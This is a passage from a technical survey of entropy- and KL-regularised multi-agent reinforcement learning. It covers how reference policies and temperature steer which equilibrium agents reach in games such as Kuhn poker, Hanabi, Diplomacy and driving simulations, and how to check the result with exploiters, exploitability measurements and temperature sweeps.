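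The perfect score in the random games is less surprising than it looks, because for these games the conjecture can be derived from the identity in the previous section. That identity gives how much closer each move of the reference brings the agents to a Nash equilibrium. Only its last term, a difference between two payoffs, depends on which equilibrium is chosen. In all 180 games, an equilibrium policy makes all of the opponent's actions equally good, so both payoffs equal the value of the game and cancel. Each move then brings the agents closer to every equilibrium by the same amount, so the equilibrium closest to the first reference stays the closest and is the one the agents reach. The random games therefore confirm that the program works, but they don't test the conjecture in games where the last term differs between equilibria, or in games with several steps. Leal also expects the conjecture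 to hold in one-shot games and considers it open for sequential ones.

Against an opponent who plays a best response, the choice of equilibrium doesn't affect the payoff. Against flawed opponents in Kuhn poker, the maximum-entropy policy did better than the CFR+ policy at every deviation tested, but by less than 0.02 chips per hand. In two of the one-shot games, CFR+ did better against 17 of 25 flawed opponents.

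### The gap in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is the only sequential game in these tests, and the only one in which Regularised Nash Dynamics clearly missed its predicted target, with a bluffing frequency of 0.180 instead of 0.201. Leal (2026), in *The Curvature Shadow*, attributes the gap to a very small loss of entropy. Near its maximum, entropy falls with the square of the distance, so a policy whose entropy is δ below the maximum lies at a distance of about

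√(2δ/κ)

from the maximum-entropy point, where κ is the curvature of the peak. In Kuhn poker, δ is 0.00083 and κ is 4.0, which gives 0.0204. The measured gap is 0.0205. A 0.3% loss of entropy thus appears as a 10% error in the bluffing frequency.

The formula holds for any point near a smooth peak, so the match does not show why the learner loses entropy. The better evidence comes from changing the temperature. As Leal lowered τ from 0.80 to 0.18, the gap shrank from 0.022 to 0.012, and the policies remained exact equilibria. At τ = 0.10, the agents cycled. The trend suggests that the gap would vanish at zero temperature, but no run could reach that temperature. Leal suspects that the gap arises because the updates give more weight to decisions that come up more often in play.

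The target also depends on these weights. The value of 0.201 comes from averaging entropy equally over all decision points. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) instead weights each decision by how often it occurs, which raises the predicted bluffing frequency for a uniform reference to 0.216. The temperature sweep stops too early to show which value the policies approach.

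### Choosing an equilibrium in advance

If the reference determines which equilibrium the agents reach, a designer can use it to target a particular one. In Kuhn poker, Leal varied the initial reference, and the bluffing frequency ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, but the agents always reached an exact equilibrium. The later steering study set the initial reference to a chosen equilibrium in each of five games and then let it move as usual. The agents ended an average of 0.007 from the target probability, with a median NashConv of 0.00005.

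The starting policy had little influence compared with the reference policy. Agents that began with a bluffing frequency of 0.05 and a reference of 0.30 ended at 0.30, and agents with the two values swapped ended at 0.05. A designer who initialises a network from a preferred policy but leaves the reference uniform should therefore expect training to move the network away from the preferred policy.

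These requests were easy in that the reference was already a Nash equilibrium. Such a reference is also an equilibrium of the regularised game, so the agents only have to find it and stay there. A designer who doesn't know the equilibria has to supply a rougher preference. When Leal shifted the reference in Kuhn poker towards the safe action, the agents bluffed 11.5% of the time, although the information projection predicted 2.9%. Keeping a reference fixed when it was not an equilibrium raised NashConv by 0.08 to 0.25.

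Steering also failed near the edge of one game's set of equilibria, where a target of 0.32 produced 0.19. By the identity above, exact updates would have stayed close to the target in this game, so the error probably arises because the program only approximately fits the policy to each update. In another game, runs with too large a step size ended at points scattered widely across the set of equilibria. Low exploitability scores would not have revealed this problem, because each point was nearly an exact equilibrium.

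All three studies are by one author and use only zero-sum games with at most 12 decision points and exact payoffs. The steering study also includes small neural networks, but only in Kuhn poker, where their results were within 0.043 of the tabular results on average.

### A desired pattern for a large population

A reference can also describe how a designer wants a population to behave. *Shaping Large Population Agent Behaviors Through Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) considers a coordinator who wants agents to occupy two sites but doesn't know how valuable each site is. The agents know that one site gives a reward of 1.5 and the other 1, minus a penalty for crowding. The coordinator supplies a reference that sends about equal numbers to each site. At τ = 0.33, the agents mostly followed the rewards and favoured the better site until crowding cancelled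 its advantage. At τ = 10, they split almost as the reference prescribed.

The left–right game from the section on large populations shows how this compromise works. Its Nash equilibrium has 66.7% of agents on the left. If the designer prefers 80% and uses that as the reference, the share on the left is 68.7% at τ = 0.1, 75% at τ = 1 and 79.4% at τ = 10.

The reference policy lets the designer express a preference without changing the payoffs, but the agents follow it only because the penalty is part of their objective. At τ = 1, an agent that maximised only the original payoff could gain 0.20 by going right. The method therefore suits a fleet that one operator trains, and is much less reliable for independent users who can change their software.

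### Policies learned from people

When agents have to work with people, a reference learned from human behaviour can keep them close to human conventions. Much of the early work used no-press Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game in which players must cooperate to succeed but cannot send messages. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) tested a planning program with a penalty, weighted by τ, for departing from a policy that imitates human players. At τ = 0.1, the program predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation policy and scored much higher than it did. At τ = 0.001, the program was at least as strong as it was without the penalty, and its play was much closer to that of humans.

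*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to self-play training. Its agent, Diplodocus, models players as differing in how closely they follow the human reference, drawing their temperatures from between 0.0001 and 0.1. After the opening turn, it chooses its own moves at τ = 0.0001. It can therefore model others as human-like without restricting its own play much. By the bound above, even an action that the reference plays once in a million times would carry a penalty of at most 0.0014, on a scale where the highest score is 1.

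In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, averaging 27% and 26% of the points. An equal share would have been 14%. An agent trained by self-play without human data averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The margins of error were too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best human players.

As in Leal's experiments, starting from the preferred policy was not enough. Agents that began with a human-imitation policy but trained without the penalty drifted away from human play and did far worse than Diplodocus against human-like opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues prove that their learning rule converges to the equilibrium of the regularised game, but only for two-player zero-sum games. With seven players, the evidence that the reference leads to a suitable equilibrium is experimental.

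A human reference can also correct the weaknesses of pure imitation. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) uses regularised learning to build stand-ins for human players of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. With three players, the imitation policies scored zero in 70.92% of games with copies of themselves, because they had learned from little data and often made fatal mistakes. After regularised training, they scored zero in 0.27% of games.

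More recent work applies the idea to driving. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, use a large model of human traffic as the reference for much smaller self-play policies. They subtract a KL penalty with weight τ and also add a reward of α log ρ(a) at every step. In a one-shot choice, the two terms together give

π(a) ∝ ρ(a)^(1 + α/τ) exp(Q(a)/τ),

so the extra reward exaggerates the reference's preferences. With α = τ and equal payoffs, a human preference of 90 to 10 becomes 99 to 1. Over several steps, the reward also favours situations in which human behaviour is easy to predict. On a benchmark that compares simulated with recorded traffic, the method raised the realism score of self-play from 0.710 to 0.741, and the best imitation model scored 0.766.

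Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much human data a reference policy needs in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They trained imitation policies on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of driving and used each as the reference for self-play on 20 billion simulated steps. In the tests, other road users followed recorded paths. Self-play without a reference caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes. With a reference trained on 30 minutes of data, the collision rate fell to 0.7%, and more data brought little improvement. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes.

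Their penalty is D(ρ, π) instead of D(π, ρ), which changes the equilibrium. The best response is no longer a softmax. For every action that the reference uses, it is

π(a) = τ ρ(a) / (μ − Q(a))

where the constant μ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference plays two actions equally often and one pays 1 less than the other. At τ = 0.1, the worse action keeps a probability of 4.8%, compared with 0.005% under the softmax rule. The reversed penalty thus preserves the variety of human behaviour, including its mistakes, much more strongly. It also permits actions that never occur in the data if they pay enough, whereas D(π, ρ) rules them out.

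The reference made the cars more cautious but slower. They took 64 steps on average to complete a scene, up from 38. In the tests with recorded traffic, cars trained with the 30-minute reference left the road in 1.4% of scenes, up from 0.6%. In the 200 most difficult scenes, they caused collisions at a rate of 2.1% to 2.8%. The recorded road users could not react to the car, so the tests measure compatibility with human driving only indirectly. Cornelisse and colleagues took their demonstrations only from the self-driving car that recorded each scene, so any habits peculiar to that car become part of the reference. They do not establish how sensitive the result is to the reference's quality.

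## Cooperative and mixed-motive tasks: using the shift on purpose

A human reference policy can steer agents towards familiar conventions, but it requires data on how people behave. A designer without such data can use the entropy bonus instead. In cooperative tasks, a strong enough bonus removes arbitrary conventions that would differ between training runs. In mixed-motive tasks, a moderate bonus can remove an equilibrium in which every agent does badly, but with other payoffs it removes the good equilibrium.

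### Teams that score well and fail together

In the three-action game from the section on entropy objectives, a pair scores 2 if both partners play action 1 or both play action 2, and −2 if one plays action 1 and the other plays action 2. Action 3 scores 1 with any partner. If many pairs train on this game without an entropy bonus, nearly all of them will settle on action 1 or action 2 and score 2 in self-play (with the partner they trained with).

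About half the pairs choose each action. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs, so these agents score 2 or −2 with equal probability, which averages 0. Agents that always play action 3 score 1. A designer who looked only at self-play scores would therefore choose the policies that do worse in cross-play.

Forkel and colleagues describe the problem in terms of symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling of situations, observations and actions that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged, such as swapping actions 1 and 2 here. A symmetric policy stays the same under every such relabelling, so always playing action 3 is symmetric but always playing action 1 is not. Other-play, an older method, finds symmetric policies by randomly relabelling each agent's game during training. The designer has to know the symmetries in advance to use other-play, but not to use an entropy bonus.

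### One policy from every start

Forkel and colleagues prove that every cooperative task with finitely many situations, actions and steps has a finite threshold temperature. Above it, learning with the one-step bonus converges to the same symmetric policy from every starting policy. Separate runs therefore produce the same policy, so cross-play and self-play scores are equal.

The proof begins with an infinitely strong bonus, under which the uniform policy is the only stopping point. Payoffs that are small compared with the temperature τ move this point slightly but do not create a second one nearby. There are also no stopping points further away, because at a high temperature the bonus pulls very unequal probabilities together more strongly than any payoff can push them apart. Every run therefore ends up close to uniform play, where there is only one stopping point. Relabelling maps stopping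 points to stopping points, so it must leave this one unchanged.

The theorem covers an idealised learner that stores a separate probability for every action after every possible history and follows the exact gradient in continuous time. An earlier version of the paper also claimed convergence for finite steps with noisy gradient estimates. An erratum withdraws that claim because of a mistake in the proof, although Forkel and colleagues still conjecture that it is true. The theorem does not cover PPO with a neural network or the maximum-entropy return, which can strengthen a convention as τ rises.

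The theorem also gives no practical value for the threshold, but one can calculate it in a small game. If both agents play actions 1 and 2 with probability p each, then shift a small probability δ from action 2 to action 1, action 1 becomes worth 8δ more than action 2. Under the softmax rule, sustaining the shift takes a payoff difference of 2τδ/p, so the shift grows if τ is below 4p. Combining τ = 4p with the softmax condition for action 3 gives a threshold of τ = 1.10. In experiments, Forkel and colleagues found a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2, which agrees with this value.

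### Why greedification recovers performance

Just above the threshold, the agents are compatible but play badly. At τ = 1.2, they choose the safe action only 44% of the time and earn 0.69 on average. Greedification replaces the trained policy with one that always takes its most probable action. In this game, that raises the score to 1 with any partner from any run.

Greedification works because the softmax rule gives the highest probability to the action with the highest value at any temperature. A very random policy can therefore still rank the actions correctly. By the end of training, the entropy bonus has removed the incompatible conventions, and greedification then removes the loss in reward from acting randomly.

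| τ | Preferred convention | Other convention | Safe action | Greedified policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 48% | 11% | 41% | the run's own convention |
| 1.07 | 38% | 18% | 44% | safe action |
| 1.20 | 28% | 28% | 44% | safe action |

The calculated policies in the table show that the greedified agents become compatible before the runs' policies match. At τ = 1.07, each run still leans towards action 1 or action 2, but the safe action is the most probable in all of them. The designer therefore needs a temperature of only about 1.04. In practice, the designer can find such a temperature by training several runs at each candidate value and choosing the lowest at which greedified self-play and cross-play scores agree.

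Greedification suits tasks in which a good policy can be deterministic. In the lopsided pennies game at τ = 1, it would make both agents always play B and raise exploitability from 0.10 to 1. Greedification also selects the action that ranked highest in training with noisy partners, so it may miss the best action if that action earns a high reward only when the partner is reliable.

### Hanabi, Overcooked and Yokai

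To test the idea with deep networks, Forkel and colleagues trained agents with independent PPO, in which each agent learns from its own observations. Their main experiments used Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25. They tried entropy coefficients from 0.01 to 0.10 in the two-player game, chose 0.05, and trained new runs with it so that lucky runs from the first set would not inflate the result. The table gives greedified scores for networks with a memory of earlier turns, from four runs per setting (five for the five-player game).

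| Players | Entropy coefficient | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 24.09 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, the higher coefficient lowered the self-play score by 0.03 points and raised the cross-play score by 9. With four or five players, agents trained at 0.01 scored almost nothing with partners they had not trained with, despite near-perfect self-play. The remaining gap between self-play and cross-play for five players suggests that 0.08 was still slightly too low for this network. A network that processes public and private information separately nearly closed the gap, scoring 23.73 in self-play and 23.59 in cross-play.

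The two-player cross-play result also beat the previous best of 24.30, set by off-belief learning, an algorithm designed to avoid arbitrary conventions. With three players, the comparison is closer. A new implementation of off-belief learning scored 24.47, between the 24.28 in the table and the 24.55 PPO scored with the other network.

The size of the two-player gain is uncertain because a separate set of four runs at a coefficient of 0.01 averaged 22.78 in cross-play instead of 15.45. The higher coefficient improved on 22.78 by less than 2 points.

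The results depended just as much on λ, a parameter between 0 and 1 that sets how PPO combines observed returns with a learned value function to estimate how good an action was. With an entropy coefficient of 0.05, the cross-play score was 7.94 at λ = 0.5, 16.18 at 0.8 and 24.48 at 0.9. A low λ makes PPO rely heavily on the value function, whose errors may favour one of two equivalent actions and so break the symmetry. But at λ = 1, which ignores the value function's predictions of later rewards, both self-play and cross-play scores fell to 14.96. Using the same entropy coefficient with a different λ may therefore not reproduce these results.

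The necessary coefficient also depends on the network. Agents without memory needed much higher values in Hanabi, perhaps because they can convey information only through very specialised conventions. The exact value matters less once it is high enough. Agents trained with different coefficients worked together almost perfectly if both coefficients were high and close to each other.

In Overcooked, two agents prepare and deliver dishes in a shared kitchen. In some layouts, greedified cross-play kept improving as the entropy coefficient rose to 0.50. Earlier studies had used at most 0.1 and sometimes as little as 0.005, so a typical hyperparameter search would have missed these higher values.

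The result was the opposite in Yokai, a cooperative game in which agents must track what they and their partners know. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores closed only at entropy coefficients so high that the agents no longer learned to play effectively. Greedification (always taking the most probable action) did not help, because the policies no longer gave good actions the highest probability.

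### A signalling game in which the method can fail

A small signalling game shows how compatibility and performance can require different temperatures. Alice sees a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and Bob tries to guess which. Alice can signal "on" or "off" with no penalty, show Bob the pet for a penalty of 3, or bail out, which ends the game with a team reward of 1. If she doesn't bail out, Bob can guess, for a reward of 10 if correct and −10 if wrong, or bail out for 1.

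The best self-play policies use "on" for one pet and "off" for the other, and earn 10. Two agents with opposite codes always guess wrong and earn −10. The best symmetric policy is for Alice to reveal the pet, which earns 10 − 3 = 7.

A slight shared tendency to link "on" with one of the pets should, by calculation, grow when τ is below 8.0 and fade when it is above. Forkel and colleagues found the same transition in training. At τ = 8.1, 8.3 and 8.5, the greedified agents from all runs were compatible and revealed the pet. Between 7.5 and 7.9, Bob still interpreted the signals as a code, but this did not affect greedified pairs because Alice always revealed the pet.

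If revealing subtracts 8 from the payoff instead of 3, the best symmetric policy is still to reveal, for a payoff of 2, but above the threshold the greedified Alice bails out and earns only 1. She bails out because Bob is too unreliable. At τ = 8, even after seeing the pet, Bob guesses correctly 71% of the time, guesses wrongly 6% of the time and otherwise bails out, for an average of 6.76 before the deduction. Revealing therefore earns an average of 3.76 when the deduction is 3 and −1.24 when it is 8, compared with 1 for bailing out.

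In the expensive version, Bob becomes reliable enough only below about τ = 4.0. By then, separate runs have already split into opposite codes. Slow annealing does not help, because the codes form as soon as the temperature drops below 8.0. The same calculation shows that the method finds the best symmetric policy for costs up to about 5.8. Between 5.8 and 9, revealing is still the best symmetric policy, but the method does not find it.

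The method can also fail in tasks without communication. In another example from Forkel and colleagues, two agents earn 3 each for matching on action 1 or action 2, 2 for matching on action 3, and nothing otherwise. Action 3 is the reliable choice with a stranger because it is the only one that stands out. But against a partner who plays almost uniformly at random, actions 1 and 2 each earn about 1 on average, and action 3 earns only 0.67. The symmetric policy therefore puts most weight on the first two actions. Greedified agents that choose between these two at random match half the time, so they average 1.5 instead of the 2 they would earn by both choosing action 3.

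### Cooperation in a repeated dilemma

In mixed-motive tasks, the entropy bonus is usually meant to change which equilibrium the agents reach. *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Learning in Stochastic Games* (Geng, Barfuss and colleagues, 2026) studies a prisoner's dilemma with a prosperous and a degraded state. An agent that cooperates pays a cost c and gives the other agent a benefit, b₁ in the prosperous state and a smaller b₂ in the degraded one. The next round takes place in the prosperous state if both agents cooperate and in the degraded state otherwise.

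Without an entropy bonus, the game has up to three stable outcomes.

| Outcome | Stable when |
|---|---|
| Both always defect | always |
| Both cooperate only in the prosperous state | γb₁ > c |
| Both always cooperate | γ(b₁ − b₂) > c |

The second condition comes from comparing two plans. An agent that keeps cooperating in the prosperous state earns b₁ − c per round, or (b₁ − c)/(1 − γ) in total. An agent that defects earns b₁ once and then nothing, because both agents defect in the degraded state. To cooperate even in the degraded state, agents also need the prospect of a higher benefit after returning to prosperity.

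In Geng and colleagues' example, agents that start with a low probability of cooperating always end up defecting if there is no entropy bonus. With a moderate bonus, they reach a mostly cooperative equilibrium from any starting point, though they cooperate slightly less often than at the original cooperative equilibrium. If the bonus is too strong, they play almost at random.

Geng and colleagues write their objective as a maximum-entropy return, but their value estimates contain only task payoffs, so learning stops where the one-step bonus would stop. If both agents cooperate with the same probability x in both states, the condition for a QRE is

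τ log(x/(1 − x)) = γ(b₁ − b₂)x² − c.

Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c in the current round. It leads to the prosperous state only if the partner also cooperates, which happens with probability x, and the next round is worth (b₁ − b₂)x more in that state. The table gives the solutions for c = 1, b₁ = 7, b₂ = 2 and γ = 0.9.

| τ | Cooperation at the poor equilibrium | Cooperation at the good equilibrium |
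|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5% | above 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 99.3% |
| 0.8 | does not exist | 98.5% |
| 1.3 | does not exist | 85% |
| 3 | does not exist | 52% |

The poor equilibrium disappears at about τ = 0.73, so at τ = 0.8 agents reach a cooperation rate of 98.5% from any starting point. The shortfall of 1.5 percentage points from full cooperation is small compared with the benefit of escaping mutual defection.

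The effect reverses if b₂ is 4 instead of 2. Permanent cooperation is still stable without a bonus, but now the cooperative equilibrium disappears, at τ = 0.55. At τ = 0.6, the agents cooperate only 18% of the time, wherever they start. As in the stag hunt, the outcome depends on which action is better against a partner who plays at random. Cooperation is better if γ(b₁ − b₂)/4 exceeds c. The left side is 1.125 in the first example and 0.675 in the second. Geng and colleagues' finding that entropy promotes cooperation therefore does not hold in general, and a designer can check this condition before relying on it.

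Their other example is a two-state version of matching pennies. One agent's choice determines whether the state changes, and the two states have opposite payoffs. Without a bonus, the policies cycle regularly when agents ignore the future (γ = 0). At γ = 0.95, they move chaotically, so a change of 0.001 in the starting policy eventually leads to a completely different path. With a bonus, every simulated run settled at uniform play.

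The agents gain nothing from cooperating because their payoffs always add up to the same total, although Geng and colleagues call this outcome "fair cooperation". As in ordinary matching pennies, the bonus stabilises learning without shifting the equilibrium.

### Escaping a poor convention

In *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) argue that random policies help cooperative agents avoid poor equilibria. Their algorithm, HASAC, extends soft actor-critic to teams and updates the agents one after another. They prove that it converges to a QRE of the game with the maximum-entropy return, but the proof does not determine which one.

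In their example, two agents each earn 5, 10 or 20 for matching on actions A, B or C, and lose 20 for a mismatch. Both start with a 60% probability of playing A and 20% for each of the others. Against such a partner, A averages −5, B −14 and C −12. Two PPO-based methods without the entropy objective therefore settled on A, the worst of the three conventions.

HASAC also settled on A at τ = 1, but reached C at τ = 5, 10 and 15. At τ = 10, the agents matched on C 91% of the time, for an average payoff of about 16.5. At τ = 15, they matched on C only 56% of the time and averaged about 3, less than the 5 they would have earned by always playing A. Greedification would raise the payoff to 20 in both cases.

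The success at τ = 5 is surprising, because alternating exact softmax responses from the same start leads to A at τ = 5 and 6.5, and to C at τ = 7. That run may have succeeded because of sampling noise or implementation details. The higher temperatures work because C, unlike stag in the stag hunt, is also the best action against a uniformly random partner.

On six sets of benchmark tasks, including robot control and team combat, HASAC scored best in 31 of 35 tasks. Most of the competing methods could not reuse old experience as HASAC does, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of entropy. A better test compared HASAC with a version that used deterministic policies plus fixed exploration noise. HASAC earned higher rewards and varied less between runs, but Liu and colleagues report this test for only one task, a simulated four-legged robot. The experiments support the claim that HASAC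 can find better team policies, but they tested agents only with the partners they trained with, so they don't show that separately trained HASAC agents would be compatible.

### Coordinating language models

*DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to teams of language models, which may settle on incompatible ways of dividing up a task. It uses a QRE with temperatures that can differ between agents and situations. One version learns only the settings used to prompt the models, and the other also fine-tunes the models. The theory guarantees a single equilibrium if the lowest temperature exceeds a measure of how strongly the agents' decisions affect one another's payoffs.

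In a two-action example, agents earn 1 for matching on the better convention, 0.7 for matching on the worse one and 0 for a mismatch. The game has three equilibria at low temperatures. Above τ = 0.261 it has only one, in which both agents mostly choose the better convention. The general theorem guarantees a single equilibrium only when τ is above 0.425, so its bound is higher than necessary even here. Agents that start from uniform play would find the better convention at any temperature. The higher temperature matters only for agents that already favour the worse one.

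The most direct evidence on regularisation comes from Text-Hanabi, a two-player game for language models. Both models stayed fixed while a small additional network learned to choose their actions and settings. Over five runs, the average score was 18.7 with DICE, 17.1 with the same temperature everywhere and 14.3 without regularisation. Multiplying all temperatures by four widened the estimated safety margin for a unique equilibrium from 0.074 to 0.118 but lowered the score to 15.4, so maximising the margin would have been a poor way to choose the temperature.

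On reasoning and planning tasks, DICE without fine-tuning scored 4.3 percentage points higher than other prompting methods, partly because it generates several answers and selects one. With a single attempt each, DICE averaged 79.8% and three agents with fixed settings averaged 78.5%, so learned coordination contributed 1.3 points. In a separate test on competition mathematics, DICE scored 86.3% with regularisation and 80.9% without it. Agents with fixed settings scored 84.0%, so learning improved accuracy with regularisation and reduced it without. Xie and colleagues could check the condition for a unique equilibrium only in Text-Hanabi, because estimating it for the larger tasks would take too much computation.

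The cross-play evidence is weaker. In Overcooked, fine-tuned DICE agents scored 114.4 with their usual partners and 114.9 with new ones. A method in which the models debate each other, without an entropy objective, scored 101.3 and 108.5, so it had no cross-play deficit for regularisation to remove. DICE's higher scores with both kinds of partner are evidence of better play, but not that entropy made incompatible agents compatible. When DICE agents failed on planning tasks with many constraints, they had typically settled on a consistent but poor convention, a plan that made practical sense but broke the task's strict requirements.

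## Checking which equilibrium the trained agents reached

No single measurement can show that agents reached the intended equilibrium. Each of the seven tests below detects a failure that the others can miss. The last test takes little enough effort to run first.

### 1. Score the agents in the original game

One check is to have the trained agents play each other and record only the task payoff, without the entropy bonus or any KL penalty. In a cooperative or mixed-motive task, this score can be compared with that of uniformly random agents and with the best score known to be possible. A low score shows that something went wrong, but not whether the cause is noise, bias or a poor equilibrium.

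In a two-player zero-sum game, this test shows much less, because two copies of the same agent average zero in a symmetric game however badly they play. Testing against fixed opponents helps a little, especially if the log records wins, draws and losses separately. In *FootsiesGym*, all the trained agents won roughly 85% to 95% of their fights against a random opponent. But they became more passive as training went on, so more of their fights against an opponent that stood still ended in a draw.

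### 2. Measure exploitability

Computing exact exploitability requires finding a best response to each agent, which used to be practical only in very small games. Rudolph and colleagues computed it for five games with between 6 and 27 million information states, compared with 936 in Leduc poker. An information state is everything a player has seen and done so far.

Their program turns each policy into a vector with one entry for every sequence of the player's own actions. The entry is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to those actions. If x and y are the two players' vectors, the first player's expected payoff is

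xᵀAy

where the matrix A contains the payoffs, weighted by the probabilities of chance events. With y fixed, Ay gives the value of each of the first player's sequences. The program then works backwards through that player's information states and picks the best action at each one. It recomputes the entries of A as needed, because the whole matrix would not fit in memory. One evaluation takes less than two minutes on ordinary hardware.

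The benchmark compared seven algorithms on Liar's Dice and four hidden-move versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex. For each algorithm and game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 random settings with three runs each, then trained the best five settings again with ten new runs each so that lucky runs would not inflate the results. Each run lasted 10 million steps. Regularised Nash Dynamics, the moving-reference method behind DeepNash, sometimes matched PPO and the other generic methods but usually did worse.

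The entropy coefficient was one of the most influential settings. Generic methods had the lowest average exploitability at coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, well above the defaults in seven popular software libraries, which range from 0 to 0.01. The PPO code rescaled its payoff estimates, so these coefficients are not temperatures in units of payoff. Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of the five games are similar, that they tested only one version of each older approach, and that longer training might change the ranking.

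Two later papers build on the benchmark, but neither repeats its comparison with the older approaches. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) retuned the generic methods on three of the games and obtained lower exploitability than Rudolph and colleagues had. Its own algorithm, VRPO, lowered exploitability by at least another 15%. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) pulls the agent towards a running average of its own past network weights instead of a uniform reference. This beat an annealed entropy bonus in most of the games tested.

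In larger games, the usual substitute for an exact best response is an exploiter, a new agent trained against the frozen policy. If x₁ and x₂ are the exploiters' policies, then

½ [ J(x₁, π₂) − J(π₁, x₂) ] ≤ exploitability(π₁, π₂)

because no exploiter can do better than an exact best response. The result is therefore only a lower bound. A successful exploiter proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may just have trained badly. The final score should come from fresh games, since choosing the exploiter's luckiest checkpoint can push the estimate above the true value.

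In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) checked how tight the bound is. Their exploiter combines a neural network with search and can consult the frozen agent's policy while searching. In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, it found 86% to 97% of the exact value. In a simplified form of Texas Hold'em, it found 99% of the possible gain against a random player but only 69% against one that always calls. An older method with a hand-written poker rule found 65% against the random player and 99% against the one that always calls. Using several kinds of exploiter and reporting the largest gain is therefore safer than relying on one.

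In chess, the exploiter trained by Timbers and colleagues beat an early agent but found no way to beat later versions. They suspect that it never won a game against them to learn from. In Go, it learned to beat a strong agent by steering the game towards final positions that the agent mistook for wins.

The exploiters in *FootsiesGym* may have had a similar limitation. One special attack requires holding a button for 15 steps and then releasing it in a particular direction, which random play does about 0.001% of the time. The trained agents almost never used this attack. The exploiters had the same settings as one group of these agents, so they could easily have missed any weakness that only this attack exposes.

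Head-to-head matches are a poor substitute for an exploiter. Timbers and colleagues trained a Leduc poker agent that was slightly more exploitable than random play. A near-equilibrium opponent won only 0.72 per game from it, although the exploiter found far larger weaknesses. In *FootsiesGym*, agents trained with Maidment and colleagues' method beat both kinds of PPO agent, yet exploiters earned more against them than against either kind of PPO agent, though the difference was not statistically significant.

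If training has converged, the bias bound limits an exploiter's gain to at most τH log n, where τ is the temperature, H is the number of steps in the task and n is the number of actions per step. If an exploiter gains more, either the agents have not converged or the effective temperature is higher than intended.

### 3. Lower the temperature, then raise it again

The experimenter starts at a high temperature τ and trains the agents until they settle, then saves them, halves τ and continues training from the saved agents. This repeats down to the lowest temperature of interest. The sweep then goes back up through the same temperatures, starting from the final agents. At each stage, the experimenter records the task score, exploitability and how often the agents take a few important actions. Training new agents at each temperature is not a substitute for this sweep, because it shows only the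 equilibria that agents reach from a random start.

The agents' policies may keep changing at the end of a stage, so one final measurement is not enough. Cui and Koeppl plotted the minimum, mean and maximum exploitability over the last ten iterations. Their calculations had no random noise, so any spread meant the policies were cycling. *Learning Graphon Mean Field Games and Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2021), which studies large populations connected by a network, used such plots to choose the lowest temperature at which exploitability did not fluctuate. It also compared the resulting exploitability with that of uniform play, a useful check on whether training achieved anything.

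A bound in *Convex Markov Games* (2024) separates the two ordinary sources of error. For an agent with |A| actions in each of |S| situations,

gain ≤ √2 × (remaining gradient) + τ log(|S| |A|)

where the remaining gradient measures how far the agent still is from optimising its regularised payoff. The first term is learning error and the second is bias. Only the bias term must shrink when τ does.

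If exploitability falls roughly in proportion to the temperature τ, this suggests ordinary bias from the regularisation, and a lower temperature or a moving reference should reduce it further. Exploitability can depart from this pattern without indicating a problem. It changes little with τ at high temperatures, because the agents are already close to uniform play, and it falls much faster than τ if each agent has a single clearly best action at the equilibrium.

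If exploitability reaches a floor or rises again, the cause is probably learning error. Training with smaller steps or more data per update, while keeping τ fixed, can confirm this. If the floor drops, bias did not cause it.

**A jump in the results, or a disagreement between the downward and upward runs,** suggests that the agents moved to a different equilibrium. Leonardos and Piliouras showed that the number and stability of equilibria can change abruptly with temperature. The first check is to repeat the stages around the gap with more training, which will close the gap if it was only slow learning but not if it is hysteresis. A one-shot two-player zero-sum game has only one QRE at each temperature, so a gap there must come from learning error.

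Fan and Farina's results show the first two patterns together. Fan and Farina trained new agents at four starting coefficients, halving each one by the end of training. The table gives exact exploitability.

| Starting coefficient | PPO, Dark Hex | PPO, tic-tac-toe | PPO, Liar's Dice | VRPO, Dark Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.141 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.232 |
| 0.05 | 0.110 | 0.105 | 0.102 | 0.102 |
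| 0.1 | 0.126 | 0.132 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| 0.2 | 0.226 | 0.179 | 0.182 | 0.107 |

When the entropy coefficient increases from 0.1 to 0.2, PPO's exploitability rises by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8, close to the doubling that bias alone would produce. Exploitability also rises as the coefficient falls below 0.05, which bias cannot explain.

VRPO needs a higher coefficient than PPO. The two algorithms differ in how they estimate an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. PPO's estimates include noise from the random actions that agents take later, and in these games that noise never disappears because equilibrium play is random. VRPO reduces this noise by averaging over those actions. If the code divides the estimates by their standard deviation, the same coefficient gives a lower temperature when there is less noise, which would shift the whole curve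 as in the table. A coefficient tuned for one algorithm may therefore be wrong for another.

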